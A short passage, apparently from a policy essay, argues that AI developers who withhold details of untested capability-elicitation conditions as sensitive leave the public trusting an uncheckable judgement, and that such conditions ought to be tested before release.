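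Under this arrangement, the public has to trust a judgement it can't check. A developer may also have commercial reasons to call a detail sensitive. Reed and colleagues note that a developer's elicitation methods may be valuable to competitors. But the objection gives developers little reason to release a model without doing the missing tests. If they know of an untested condition so promising that naming it would help an attacker, they should test it before release.
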